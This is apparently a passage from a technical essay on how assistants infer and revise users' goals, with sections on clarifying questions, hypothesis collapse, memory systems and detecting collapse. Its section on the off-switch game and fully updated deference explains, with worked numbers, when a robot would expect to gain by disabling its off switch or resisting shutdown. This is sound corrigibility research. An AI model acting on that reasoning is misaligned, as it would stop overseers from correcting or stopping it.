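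Both choices are correct if the weights are accurate. But suppose the planner has p = 0.95 and is right only 70 per cent of the time. It loses an average of 3 units per decision, when asking would have lost it only 1, and because it doesn't ask, it never gets the answers that would correct p. Too much doubt is less likely to last. A planner with p = 0.7 that is right 95 per cent of the time asks needless questions, but the answers usually confirm its guess, so p rises.

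Premature collapse persists because the planner stops asking the questions that could correct it. A planner that over-counts the five cheap dinners from one shopping trip gives low-salt a weight of 0.0008 instead of 0.045. If a salty dinner means a loss of 100 units for a low-salt user, a question about salt is worth 4.5 units at a weight of 0.045 but only 0.08 units at 0.0008. The over-counting planner therefore doesn't ask, even though it needs the answer more.

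Looking further ahead helps a little, because one answer can improve many dinners. With a loss of 10 and p = 0.95, an answer that applies to the next three dinners is worth 1.5 units, which justifies the question. If the alternative hypothesis has a weight of only 0.0008, the answer would have to apply to 125 dinners to justify the question.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used similar reasoning in the late 1990s for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut did nothing, asked or opened the calendar, depending on how probable it was that the user wanted help. The threshold between doing nothing and acting is

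p* = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where harm is what an unwanted action costs the user and benefit is what a wanted one gains. If the benefit is four times the harm, LookOut should act at any probability above 0.2.

### Assistants that calculate the value of a question

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to language models. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a small set of weighted hypotheses about what the user wants. To evaluate a question, it picks a hypothesis according to the weights, simulates how a user with that goal would answer, updates the weights and scores the best action it could then take. It asks only if the average score across simulations, minus a penalty for the messages, is higher than the score for acting at once.

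In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. An assistant trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about 6 points. When simulated users could correct a bad answer afterwards, REVOIR asked for less clarification, since an easy correction serves the same purpose as a question.

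Reasoning models without such a calculation did not find this balance on their own. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a similar rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. The agent in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it use its tools.

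All of these methods depend on the assistant's own estimate of what it doesn't know. If every one of REVOIR's hypotheses describes a thrifty user, every simulated answer confirms the existing plan, and asking appears worthless. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this dependence when grading agents by giving all the facts to a solver, which calculates how much worse a plan could turn out if one fact stayed hidden. This kind of test can catch a confident agent that should have asked, but an assistant in someone's kitchen has no solver with access to the user's goal.

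### Evidence that the assistant produces itself

A planner that doesn't ask still sees whether the user accepts its suggestions, and this can make matters worse. Suppose it suggests a cheap dinner every evening. A user who wants cheap meals accepts 95 per cent of the time, while one who wants low-salt meals still accepts 80 per cent of the time because finding another recipe is a nuisance.

An acceptance then favours the cheap goal by only 1.2 to 1, while a refusal favours the low-salt goal by 4 to 1. Over 20 dinners, a typical low-salt user accepts 16 suggestions and refuses four. A planner that uses the right likelihoods starts at 5 to 1 in favour of the cheap goal and ends at about 3 to 1 in favour of the low-salt goal.

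Now suppose the planner treats each acceptance as a free choice of a cheap dinner, which counts as 3-to-1 evidence that the user wants cheap dinners, and each refusal as equally strong evidence against. After the same 20 dinners, it puts the odds at 2.7 million to 1 in favour. It has mostly measured how willing the user is to accept its suggestions, and it becomes more certain as it makes more of them.

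The planner has to log what it offered and estimate how often people accept suggestions they don't much like. It could also occasionally suggest a low-salt dinner, which would reveal more about the user's goal than another cheap one.

### Confident and wrong

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well assistants work out what a user wants before they act. A simulated user starts with a vague request. For example, a user who wants a particular toy excavator says "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant has up to 15 turns to ask questions, with instructions to keep asking until it is confident and then commit to a choice.

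After every turn, the researchers open a separate thread and have the assistant rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is the true one. The candidates never appear in the main conversation, so the ranking shows where the true task stands without giving it away. The turn on which the assistant commits is its commit turn. For five models, the researchers also calculated how evenly the model spread its probability over the candidates. They called a run confident if this spread was below the median of all runs, which gives four outcomes:

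| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| True task ranked first | Confidently correct | Lucky correct |
| Another task ranked first | Confidently wrong | Honestly uncertain |

Across 14 models, the true task ranked first at the commit turn in 22 per cent of shopping runs, 28 per cent of runs on professional work and 32 per cent of runs on computer tasks such as coding. Guessing would give about 7 per cent. Qwen3.5-35B did best on shopping, with 54 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on professional work, with 40 per cent, and on computer tasks, with 61 per cent. The next table shows the results for the five models with confidence data, in per cent.

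| Model | Shopping: right | Shopping: confidently wrong | Professional: right | Professional: confidently wrong | Computer: right | Computer: confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 8 | 34 | 9 | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 36 | 18 | 48 | 18 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 43 | 22 | 32 | 25 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 36 | 25 | 7 | 25 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24 | 43 | 39 | 17 | 39 | 18 |

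For some models, confidence was a poor guide to when to stop. On the computer tasks, GPT-5.4-mini was right in about 6 of its 47 confident runs and 9 of its 38 uncertain ones. Confidence was a much better guide for Qwen3.5-397B, which was right in about 60 per cent of its confident runs and 22 per cent of its uncertain ones. Runs were counted as confident if the model's confidence was above that of the median run, so these figures can't be used to check whether a model that states 90 per cent confidence is right 90 per cent of the time.

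GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on average in every domain, while Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine. This pattern looks like the loop described above, but the data don't prove that confidence made GPT-5.4 stop. Its measured uncertainty hardly changed during the conversation, so it committed without becoming surer. Qwen3.5-9B asked far more questions but was still confidently wrong in 36 per cent of shopping runs.

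What the assistant asks matters too. In a smaller shopping test with clearer opening requests, 50 people took the assistant's place and identified the right product 48 per cent of the time. The best model reached 37 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance with so few sessions, but the median model reached about 25 per cent. The models could interpret good answers but had not asked the questions that produced them. When they ranked the products after reading the people's conversations instead of their own, the median rose to 49.5 per cent.

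Dai and colleagues reduced false confidence in Qwen3.5-9B by training it on shopping conversations with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for ranking the true product high when it committed. On a held-out set, confidently wrong runs fell from 53 to 19 per cent, and uncertain runs rose from 32 to 58 per cent. Accuracy rose only from 15 to 24 per cent, so the main gain was that the model was less sure when it was wrong. Conversations also became slightly shorter.

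The simulated user's wishes also develop as the assistant brings things up. When the researchers switched this off in the test with clearer requests, all three assistants scored higher. But the simulator only moves the user towards the fixed target, so the test can't show an assistant talking someone into the wrong product, which is the worst form of self-produced evidence.

### Letting a person overrule the machine

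The same calculation determines whether a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action with value U for a person. The person knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, a rational person lets it act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. With E for the average over the robot's beliefs, the gain from waiting is

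E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action's value U is +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. At p = 0.7, acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 7, so the robot gains 3 by waiting. At p = 0.95 it gains only 0.5. The gain is (1 − p) × 10, the same as for the planner's question. Once the robot assigns zero probability to U being negative, it gains nothing by waiting, and even the slightest penalty for waiting makes it act at once.

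People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, the gain in this example becomes 10 × (1 − p − e), so the robot has a reason to wait only if it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. At p = 0.99 and e = 0.05, the gain is −0.4, so the robot expects to do better by disabling the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, when the person isn't fully rational.

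An assistant is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Even a rational person may not be the best judge when each side has private information. In a game from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot knows which version of an operating system some file-deletion code is compatible with, but only the person knows which version is running. In this game, always waiting for the person's decision is not the best policy.

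### When the robot's model is wrong

The guarantee in the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes them unsound. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one game out of ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

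The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and treats the person's orders as evidence. But it has no doubt about its formula, which contains the error. It rates the risky action higher whatever the value of θ, so no order can change its choice. As a result, the person loses 50 units in 5 per cent of games, or 2.5 per game on average. No game can earn more than 2, so the person has a net loss on average whatever they do. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because its formula gives it no reason to obey.

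In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a more ordinary fault, a feature missing from the robot's model. They prove that a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, provided its model is correct. In simulations where the model lacked features, however, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. The meal planner would have this problem if its model left out salt, because an order for an expensive low-salt dinner would look like a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

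### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even if the machine's uncertainty is initially sound. According to LessWrong's page on the *Problem of fully updated deference*, an AI that defers to people because they know more about its goal would do better to learn what it can from them and then act alone. A sufficiently capable AI would foresee this and might resist shutdown now to finish learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a robot that has other ways to learn about U may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

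An AI has no reason to defer to people if their behaviour carries no information about the goal. Making its uncertainty impossible to resolve, an option discussed on the page, therefore wouldn't keep it deferring to them. Once it has learned all it can, it will act on the average of the remaining goals as if that average were a fixed goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that an AI with a weak prior converges gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. He argued that it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out every other goal. If the prior excluded the true goal but included one that differed by 0.1 per cent, he said,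 people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more information isn't worth what it takes to get it, which can happen well before the AI is certain. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the central question in the dispute is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

The meal planner example supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point. A weight of 0.0008 is above zero but low enough to stop the planner from asking, and over-counting evidence can produce it from a reasonable prior. Russell's reply therefore depends on sound likelihoods as well as a wide prior. But failing to ask about salt is very different from resisting shutdown, which also requires an AI to be able to predict its own later conclusions and to have the means to prevent people from stopping it.

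### Asking too much, and checks that ignore confidence

Making an assistant doubt everything isn't a good solution either. A planner that is right 95 per cent of the time and always asks loses 1 unit per dinner by asking and saves only half a unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. Chen and colleagues found that even harmless questions can confuse a language model, and an assistant that always asks first runs that risk on every request.

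A planner loses less if it confirms the goal at fixed points. Suppose it checks the user's goal before every tenth dinner, whatever weights it gives the possible goals, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it has had the wrong goal from the start. Over 50 dinners, it loses an average of 150 units without checks and 32 with them, of which 27 are lost before the first check and 5 come from asking the five questions. If it was almost certainly right, the checks waste about 5 units. The checks reduce the average loss whenever the real chance of a wrong goal is above about 1.2 per cent, whatever the planner's own estimate of that chance.

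Checks can also depend on the stakes. If the planner caps p at 0.98 when deciding whether to ask, a question is always worth at least 2 per cent of the possible loss. The planner would then not ask about an ordinary dinner with 10 units at stake, but would ask about one where the user could lose 100. LookOut had another safeguard, an icon that let the user start the scheduling service directly when the program had wrongly stayed silent.

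Milli and colleagues propose a trial period for robots that take orders, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model would have led it to do the same. If the match is poor, it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this improved results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them in the long run when it wasn't. But Carey points out that a robot unable to tell a good action from a bad one would pass the check and then choose the bad one indefinitely.

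Carey proposes hard-coding shutdown instead. In the game with the sign error, this lets the person order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys, which raises the average result to 0.9 units. The approach fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey therefore calls for a small, verified shutdown module that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove, but doesn't offer a design for one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes keeping the switch working one of the agent's goals, so the agent's reason to preserve it doesn't depend on doubt about what people want.

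The wording of a confirmation question also matters. Many people who also want less salt will say yes to "Shall I keep the dinners cheap?", and the planner will count the answer as more evidence that the goal is to save money. "What matters most to you about next week's dinners?" takes longer to answer, but it lets the user name a goal the planner has dropped or never had.

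## Bringing back discarded hypotheses

Resurrection means returning a discarded hypothesis to the working set and scoring it again. If a user names a goal that the planner dropped weeks ago, the planner has to restore it and give it a fair weight. Usually nobody names the goal, and the planner has to find it again without help.

Rejuvenation alters a surviving particle. A small change to "cheap meals on weekdays" may give "cheap meals at weekends", but it won't give "less salt". A resurrected hypothesis comes from outside the surviving set, and can come from a generator that writes new hypotheses, an archive of earlier ones such as HyperTrace's long-term store, or the evidence log. The distinction is not strict. The goal move in Sequential Inverse Plan Search also draws a complete new goal, but accepts or rejects it by comparing it with a surviving particle.

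### Proposing goals again after every move

For the block game, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended inverse plan search so that it generates new goals after every move. With room for N goals, the open-ended version works like this:

1. Propose N goals, using the blocks on the table and the latest move.
2. Simulate how a person with each new goal would have planned from the first move onwards.
3. Give each new goal the weight P(goal) × P(all moves so far | goal) ÷ Q(goal), where Q is the chance of proposing that goal.
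4. Multiply the weight of each older goal by the probability of the latest move under it.
5. Resample the combined collection down to N goals and merge duplicates.

The proposals come from a simple model of letter sequences that completes partial words, so a tower reading "ong" might suggest "song". The program first tries the tower that received the last block. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the program checks whether the person might have moved the block to reach one underneath. If neither works, it picks another tower. This takes about a thousandth of a second, but the program doesn't check whether the earlier moves make sense for the proposed word until the third step.

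Like the proposal correction in a Metropolis–Hastings move, dividing by Q stops the program from favouring a goal just because it proposes that goal often.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with 100 people. Each person watched 8 of 16 scenarios and could add or remove guesses at several points. They knew only that the answer was an English word of three to eight letters. In some scenarios, the obvious completions were good guesses. In others, a later move made those completions irrational, the opening moves were misleading, or the word was long or uncommon.

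The table shows how the methods performed with the faster of two planning models. Accuracy is the average probability that a method gave to the right word.

| Method | Words tracked | Seconds per move | Accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 145–807 | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Open-ended search | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended search | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
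| Open-ended search | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposals without step 3 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

Sampling beat the exact calculation it approximates, probably because its proposals favour words that complete a visible tower, which suited the 16 hand-built scenarios. The speed advantage is more likely than this one to carry over to other tasks. Extra particles barely changed the average but made single runs much more dependable, which matters because a real user only gets one run.

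The misleading openings come closest to premature collapse. In one, the first few moves suggested "atom" and "custom" but were only steps towards another word. After eight moves, both people and the program with two particles still gave those two words a lot of weight. With more particles, the program mostly avoided getting stuck. This makes sense because a newly proposed word has to be drawn into the sample, and when the sample has only two places, it will often be left out.

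Overall, the two-particle version matched people's guesses best, with an overlap of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact inference scored 0.31, and the guesses of two groups of people overlapped by 0.44. The researchers had tuned the program to match people, so this is only modest evidence that people think this way.

Proposing goals again doesn't help if the generator rarely proposes the right one. When the word was "chump", most people missed it until the final move because "jump" and "hump" came to mind first. The two-particle program also missed it, while exact inference gave it a noticeable probability two moves earlier.

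Generating good hypotheses may be harder for an assistant than in the block game. In the game, the towers on the table preserve most of what the person has done, so the latest state is a good source of hypotheses. A meal planner's generator would also need to see older evidence, such as a doctor's advice that the user mentioned in March, because tonight's dinner doesn't show it.

### Allowing for a change of goal

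A planner with a short list can keep every goal within reach by never letting its weight fall too low. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed a method called fixed share for combining the predictions of several "experts" when the best expert changes over time. Each goal hypothesis can play the part of an expert. After the usual Bayesian update, the planner mixes in a little of the original prior:

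next weights = (1 − α) × latest posterior + α × prior

This is the earlier assumption that the user picks a new goal with probability α before each dinner. With α = 0.02 and a prior of 0.10 for low-salt, the probability of low-salt is at least 0.002 at the start of every dinner.

Suppose again that each contrary dinner is three times as probable under low-salt as under cheap, and no more probable under quick than under cheap. After five cheap dinners, it takes five contrary ones for low-salt to become the most probable hypothesis, compared with seven under plain Bayes. After 50 cheap dinners, it takes six, compared with 52. With more than 50 cheap dinners it still takes six, because the weights have settled by then.

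Fixed share also comes with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of choices. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Regret is the planner's total log loss minus that of an observer who knew in advance when the goal would change and what it would change to. For T dinners, n goals with equal priors and k changes, an analysis by Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, gives

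regret ≤ (k + 1) ln n + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term accounts for identifying a goal in each of the k + 1 stretches, the second for the changes, and the third for the dinners at which the planner allowed for a change that didn't happen. With three goals, seven changes in a year and α = 0.02, the bound is about 43. The planner's probability for the user's actual choice is then at least 89 per cent of the observer's, on a geometric average. The bound applies only to predictions and doesn't guarantee that the planner has identified the right goal, because a wrong goal can also predict dinners well.

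The best α depends on how often a user changes their mind, which varies between users. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, shows how to tune α automatically. The extra loss is no larger than that of estimating the bias of a coin, but the memory required grows with the number of goals times the number of rounds.

A filter with 20 particles benefits much less from this. At α = 0.02, a lost low-salt hypothesis reappears about once every 25 dinners, compared with once every 11 at the earlier rate of 5 per cent.

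### Goals that come and go

People often return to a goal they had before. A user may want cheap dinners at the end of each month, or low-salt ones whenever a parent visits. Fixed share treats a goal that the user pursued for weeks in spring exactly like one they have never had. Bousquet and Warmuth's method, mixing past posteriors, gives it a head start:

next weights = (1 − α) × latest posterior + α × average of all earlier weights

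The average includes the prior and the posterior after every earlier dinner. In another version, recent posteriors count for more, which gives better bounds.

Suppose the planner starts with 1,000 equally weighted goals. Over the past 100 dinners, the low-salt goal held nearly all the weight for the first 30, and the cheap goal held nearly all of it for the next 70. At α = 0.02, fixed share adds only 0.00002 to the low-salt goal's weight before each dinner, while mixing past posteriors adds about 0.006. If the user returns to low-salt meals, the low-salt goal takes the lead after ten dinners under fixed share and after five under mixing past posteriors, provided that no other goal explains those dinners better than the cheap goal does. A goal that the user has never had gains less weight under mixing past posteriors than under fixed share, because the prior is only one of the hundred distributions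 being averaged.

For years nobody had a Bayesian justification for this rule. *Putting Bayes to sleep*, by Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, supplies one by letting each hypothesis be awake or asleep. An awake hypothesis makes its own predictions, while a sleeping one copies the combined prediction of the awake ones, so new evidence doesn't change its weight. If low-salt falls asleep when the cheap spell begins, the seventy cheap dinners that follow don't lower its weight.

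Koolen and colleagues also give a version that stores two weights per goal, one for each state. Its advantage over fixed share grows with the number of goals. With a million goals and a user who switches seven times in a year between two of them, the bound on regret is about 145 for fixed share and 97 for the sleeping version, if someone sets the switching rates knowing how often the user switches. In terms of the observer's probabilities, these bounds guarantee 67 per cent and 77 per cent respectively.

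The plain average requires storing only one running total per goal. Favouring recent posteriors requires keeping all of them. For a million goals, storing one posterior a day takes 365 million numbers after a year. Bousquet and Warmuth describe an approximation whose storage grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Rereading the evidence log

An assistant that keeps the evidence log can infer discarded hypotheses again, so it doesn't need to archive them. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language-model assistants. For each new request, a trained model called the writer reads the request and the stored interactions, then writes a short list of records for a separate agent to use. Each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the messages that support it, the situations it applies to, and its status.

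For the meal planner, one record might contain the claim that the user wants less salt, with message 12 as its source, dinners as its scope, and active as its status. The other possible statuses are superseded, for a preference that has changed, and retracted, for one the user has withdrawn. The system doesn't carry records over to the next request, so if the writer wrongly marked the salt preference as superseded last week, that record doesn't affect what it writes today. But the log includes the assistant's earlier replies, so a mistake that appeared in one of them can still mislead the writer.

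Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2. An agent using a large Qwen model answered 53.7 per cent correctly with HabitusMem, 48.9 per cent with the best competing memory system and 56.9 per cent when it read the whole history. With a DeepSeek model, the figures were 48.4, 43.8 and 52.7 per cent. When the agents wrote their own answers, a language-model judge rated those based on HabitusMem's records above those based on the full history.

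On VitaBench 2.0, a test of shopping, delivery and travel tasks, the Qwen agent attempted each task four times. It succeeded on all four attempts in 13.1 per cent of tasks with HabitusMem and 13.0 per cent with the full history. With an ordinary summary, it succeeded at least once on 61 per cent of tasks but on all four attempts in only 7 per cent. The agent seems to have had to work out the user's preference from the summary again on each attempt, with varying success.

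Most of the gain on the questions came from training the writer to select what a request needs. Without the request, accuracy with the Qwen agent fell from 53.7 to 40.0 per cent. The records' structure mattered much less, since plain notes from a similarly trained writer scored 52.4 per cent. Leaving out the training examples on revising old beliefs didn't lower accuracy, which was 54.4 per cent without them. None of the comparisons has the same writer update a stored memory instead of rereading the log, so how much rereading contributes is unknown.

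HabitusMem also rereads less than its design suggests. On PersonaMem-v2, the median input to the writer was 7,125 tokens, while the full history was about 32,000 tokens. The system kept the first 32,000 characters of each history and dropped the rest. On VitaBench, it kept the beginning and the most recent part. If the only mention of the doctor's advice is in a dropped part, the system can't recover the low-salt hypothesis.

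*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) trains small models to infer a person's goal from their actions. In principle, the model generates its hypotheses from scratch at every step, based on everything the person has done so far. It receives the person's whole path in the grid-world tests, but in the household tests the prompt contains only a "key action history", and a particle filter maintains the goal hypotheses over time. The household version therefore combines fresh inference with an ordinary particle filter, which can lose hypotheses.

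The training method guards against collapse directly. For each set of goals and weights q that the model writes, it receives the reward

Σ q × ln[P(actions | goal) × P(goal)] − Σ q × ln q

The second sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the weights, which is higher when they are more even. With the meal planner's three goals and one cheap dinner, the reward is highest at the exact posterior of 0.68, 0.27 and 0.045. Without the entropy term, it would be highest with all the weight on cheap.

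In the household simulation, a helper guided by the trained model made the other agent 19.1 per cent faster. The gain fell to 10.3 per cent when the model gave only one hypothesis, and to 5.2 per cent when the researchers trained it without the entropy term. In a test with 12 students, the helper made them 19.7 per cent faster, compared with 2.6 per cent for the same model without the training.

An assistant that infers the goal from scratch each time can easily return to any goal it has discarded, but this can also make it erratic. In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speed-up because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round before it had picked anything up.

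### Finding the reading that went wrong

When a user rejects a suggestion, the assistant can look for the particular misreading that led to it, rather than drop all its assumptions at once, as the model was told to do in the prompted rollback described earlier. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci that estimates which of the assistant's earlier conclusions ruled out what the user wanted.

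Suppose the planner has concluded that dinner must be cheap, low in calories and quick. Only one of six dinners meets all three conditions, and the user rejects it. Of the other five, three break only the calorie condition, one breaks only the price condition, and one breaks both the calorie and time conditions. Loci then does the following:

1. Assume a reliability for each conclusion, such as 90 per cent.
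2. Weight each remaining dinner by multiplying 0.9 for every condition it meets and 0.1 for every condition it breaks. A dinner that breaks one condition gets 0.081, and the dinner that breaks two gets 0.009.
3. Score each condition by the share of the total weight on dinners that it rules out.

The calorie condition scores 0.76, price 0.24 and time 0.03. The scores can add up to more than one because several conclusions may be wrong at once. If the highest score is below a lower threshold, the planner carries on as before. If it is between the lower threshold and an upper one, the planner checks with the user. If it is above the upper threshold, the planner removes the condition without asking.

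Morosini and colleagues tested this in a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. In one version, they chose the questions and planted the errors. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user, and made its own mistakes. The table shows how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant needed after its first failure.

| Repair method | Planted errors | Free conversation |
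|---|---|---|
| Start again | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| Check the latest conclusions first | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Loci, always checking with the user | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Loci, with both thresholds | 10.0 | 8.1 |

Starting again did badly because it discarded every good answer along with the bad one, and the assistant could repeat its mistake. The earlier advice to open a new chat avoids this because the user pastes in a complete request. Recovery also took longer when Llama had to find its own errors. Loci's ranking needed 41 per cent fewer interactions than Llama's when every suspect was checked.

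In dialogues about hotel and other bookings, the gap was smaller. Loci needed 2.6 further interactions and a fresh start needed 3.2. Removing suspects without checking worked even better there, because one direct question could recover anything removed by mistake.

Loci reacts only to failures, so a user who puts up with salty dinners never triggers it. It also needs a complete list of candidates and a goal that stays the same. If the user wanted low-calorie meals until last week, Loci may strike out a conclusion that was right when the assistant drew it. The next dinner might still be fine, but the planner would lose a preference that could return later. HabitusMem's "superseded" status keeps that information.

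### False revivals and computing time

Any method that lets the right goal return also lets wrong ones return. With fixed share at 0.02, six low-salt dinners for the visiting parent in the earlier example would switch the planner to the low-salt hypothesis. One cheap dinner is enough to switch it back, so the mistake does little harm.

A larger archive makes false revivals more likely because the planner tests more hypotheses. Suppose a planner tests 1,000 archived goals against the last three dinners and revives any that makes those dinners at least 27 times as probable as the current goal does. If the current goal is right, each wrong goal has at most a one-in-27 chance of passing, which allows up to 37 false revivals on average. The planner can avoid most of them by scoring each goal on the whole log and including its prior, as open-ended inverse plan search does. Otherwise, it should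 use a revived goal only as a reason to ask a question.

Scoring on the whole log takes longer as the history grows, as do exact rejuvenation moves. For open-ended inverse plan search, the computation can grow with the square of the number of moves, but in practice it grew almost linearly because the program could reuse earlier calculations. HabitusMem's writer takes about 17 seconds per new request on one graphics processor, although the agent then reads about 500 tokens of memory instead of 32,000.

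### When the user wants a hypothesis to stay gone

Suppose the user tells the planner to forget that they were limiting their salt. They may want it to stop using that information or to erase it. A system that rereads its log or consults an archive can easily fail to do either.

HabitusMem marks such a preference as retracted and keeps the original messages. Lu and colleagues tested this with ten short histories in which a user withdrew a preference. The writer recorded the withdrawal every time, but the Qwen agent answered correctly in one case and the DeepSeek agent in two. In the other cases the agents were given the instruction but didn't follow it. They answered correctly in nine cases out of ten when the preference had been superseded instead of withdrawn.

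The record of a retraction can repeat what the user wanted removed. In one example, a user asked the assistant to forget their preference for modernist over colonial architecture, and HabitusMem wrote a record that spelled out the preference and labelled it retracted. Lu and colleagues argue that the agent needs these details to recognise and avoid the same preference when it is worded differently. This worked in the example, where the agent rejected three suggestions that relied on the old preference, but anyone who can read the memory can still see that preference.

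To erase the information, the planner has to delete the original message and every summary, stored hypothesis and weight that depends on it. Under plain Bayes, it can remove a dinner's influence by dividing each goal's weight by that dinner's likelihood under that goal and rescaling. With mixed past posteriors, it has to recalculate everything from that dinner onwards, so it needs the rest of the log. A written summary can't be corrected by calculation, so the assistant would have to rewrite it from what remains.

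Even a fully deleted hypothesis may return. If the user keeps choosing low-salt dinners, a planner that continues to propose goals will soon infer the same preference from the new choices. Preventing this requires a lasting instruction, but "never infer that this user avoids salt" reveals what the user wanted forgotten. A broader rule, such as "don't infer health concerns from this user's meals", reveals less. The agents' poor record with retracted preferences suggests that a separate program should enforce the rule by removing any matching hypothesis before the language model sees it.

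## Detecting collapse in a deployed assistant

The remedies described so far use computing time or storage, or try the user's patience, so an assistant needs a way to tell when it has probably discarded the user's true goal. This is hard because the assistant never observes that goal. For example, two meal planners might both give "cheap" a weight of 0.98. One learned this from many separate choices by a thrifty user. The other dropped the low-salt hypothesis after a single dinner, and its user puts up with the results. Both planners suggest the same dinners and have stopped asking questions.

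### Measuring the weights

The cheapest checks use the planner's own numbers. Entropy measures how evenly the weight spreads over the goals:

entropy = −Σ weight × log₂(weight)

With three goals, the entropy of the goal weights ranges from 0 bits, when one goal has all the weight, to 1.58 bits, when all three have equal weight. A planner can also count the distinct goals in its sample, or calculate the effective sample size after merging identical particles.

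| State of the planner | Entropy | Distinct goals | ESS after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap dinner, weighed correctly | 1.09 | 3 | 1.85 |
| Five separate cheap dinners, weighed correctly | 0.17 | 3 | 1.05 |
| Five dinners from one shopping trip, counted as five choices | 0.17 | 3 | 1.05 |
| Twenty copies of cheap after resampling | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The second and third rows are identical, although the second planner's confidence is justified and the third planner has collapsed prematurely. No measure of the weights can distinguish the two planners, because they differ in how strong their evidence was.

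Merging matters for the last row, because 20 unmerged copies of one goal would still have a perfect ESS of 20.

The count of distinct goals is more useful, but a low count doesn't always indicate premature collapse. After five separate cheap dinners, the low-salt goal should have a weight of 0.0008, so a filter with 20 particles will usually have no copy of it even when it is working correctly. If the hypotheses are sentences, the program has to group them by meaning, as HyperTrace does, before counting them.

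An example from robotics shows how far these numbers can mislead. *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar, 2026) simulates a small drone that estimates its position in a mapped room from its heading and four distance sensors, which moving obstacles sometimes block. In the larger of two rooms, a standard particle filter was wrong by about 12 cm on average, but its particles spread only about 4 cm around their mean. The filter understated its error by a factor of about three because it could not detect that the sensor readings were bad.

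### Surprise

A planner can also check whether the user's choices still fit its predictions. Robot builders use this idea for the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone picks up a robot and puts it down elsewhere. Each particle is a possible position. As Thrun et al. explain in *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005), once all the particles have gathered around one position, the filter can't recover if that position is wrong. Augmented Monte Carlo localisation, the remedy they describe, adds three steps:

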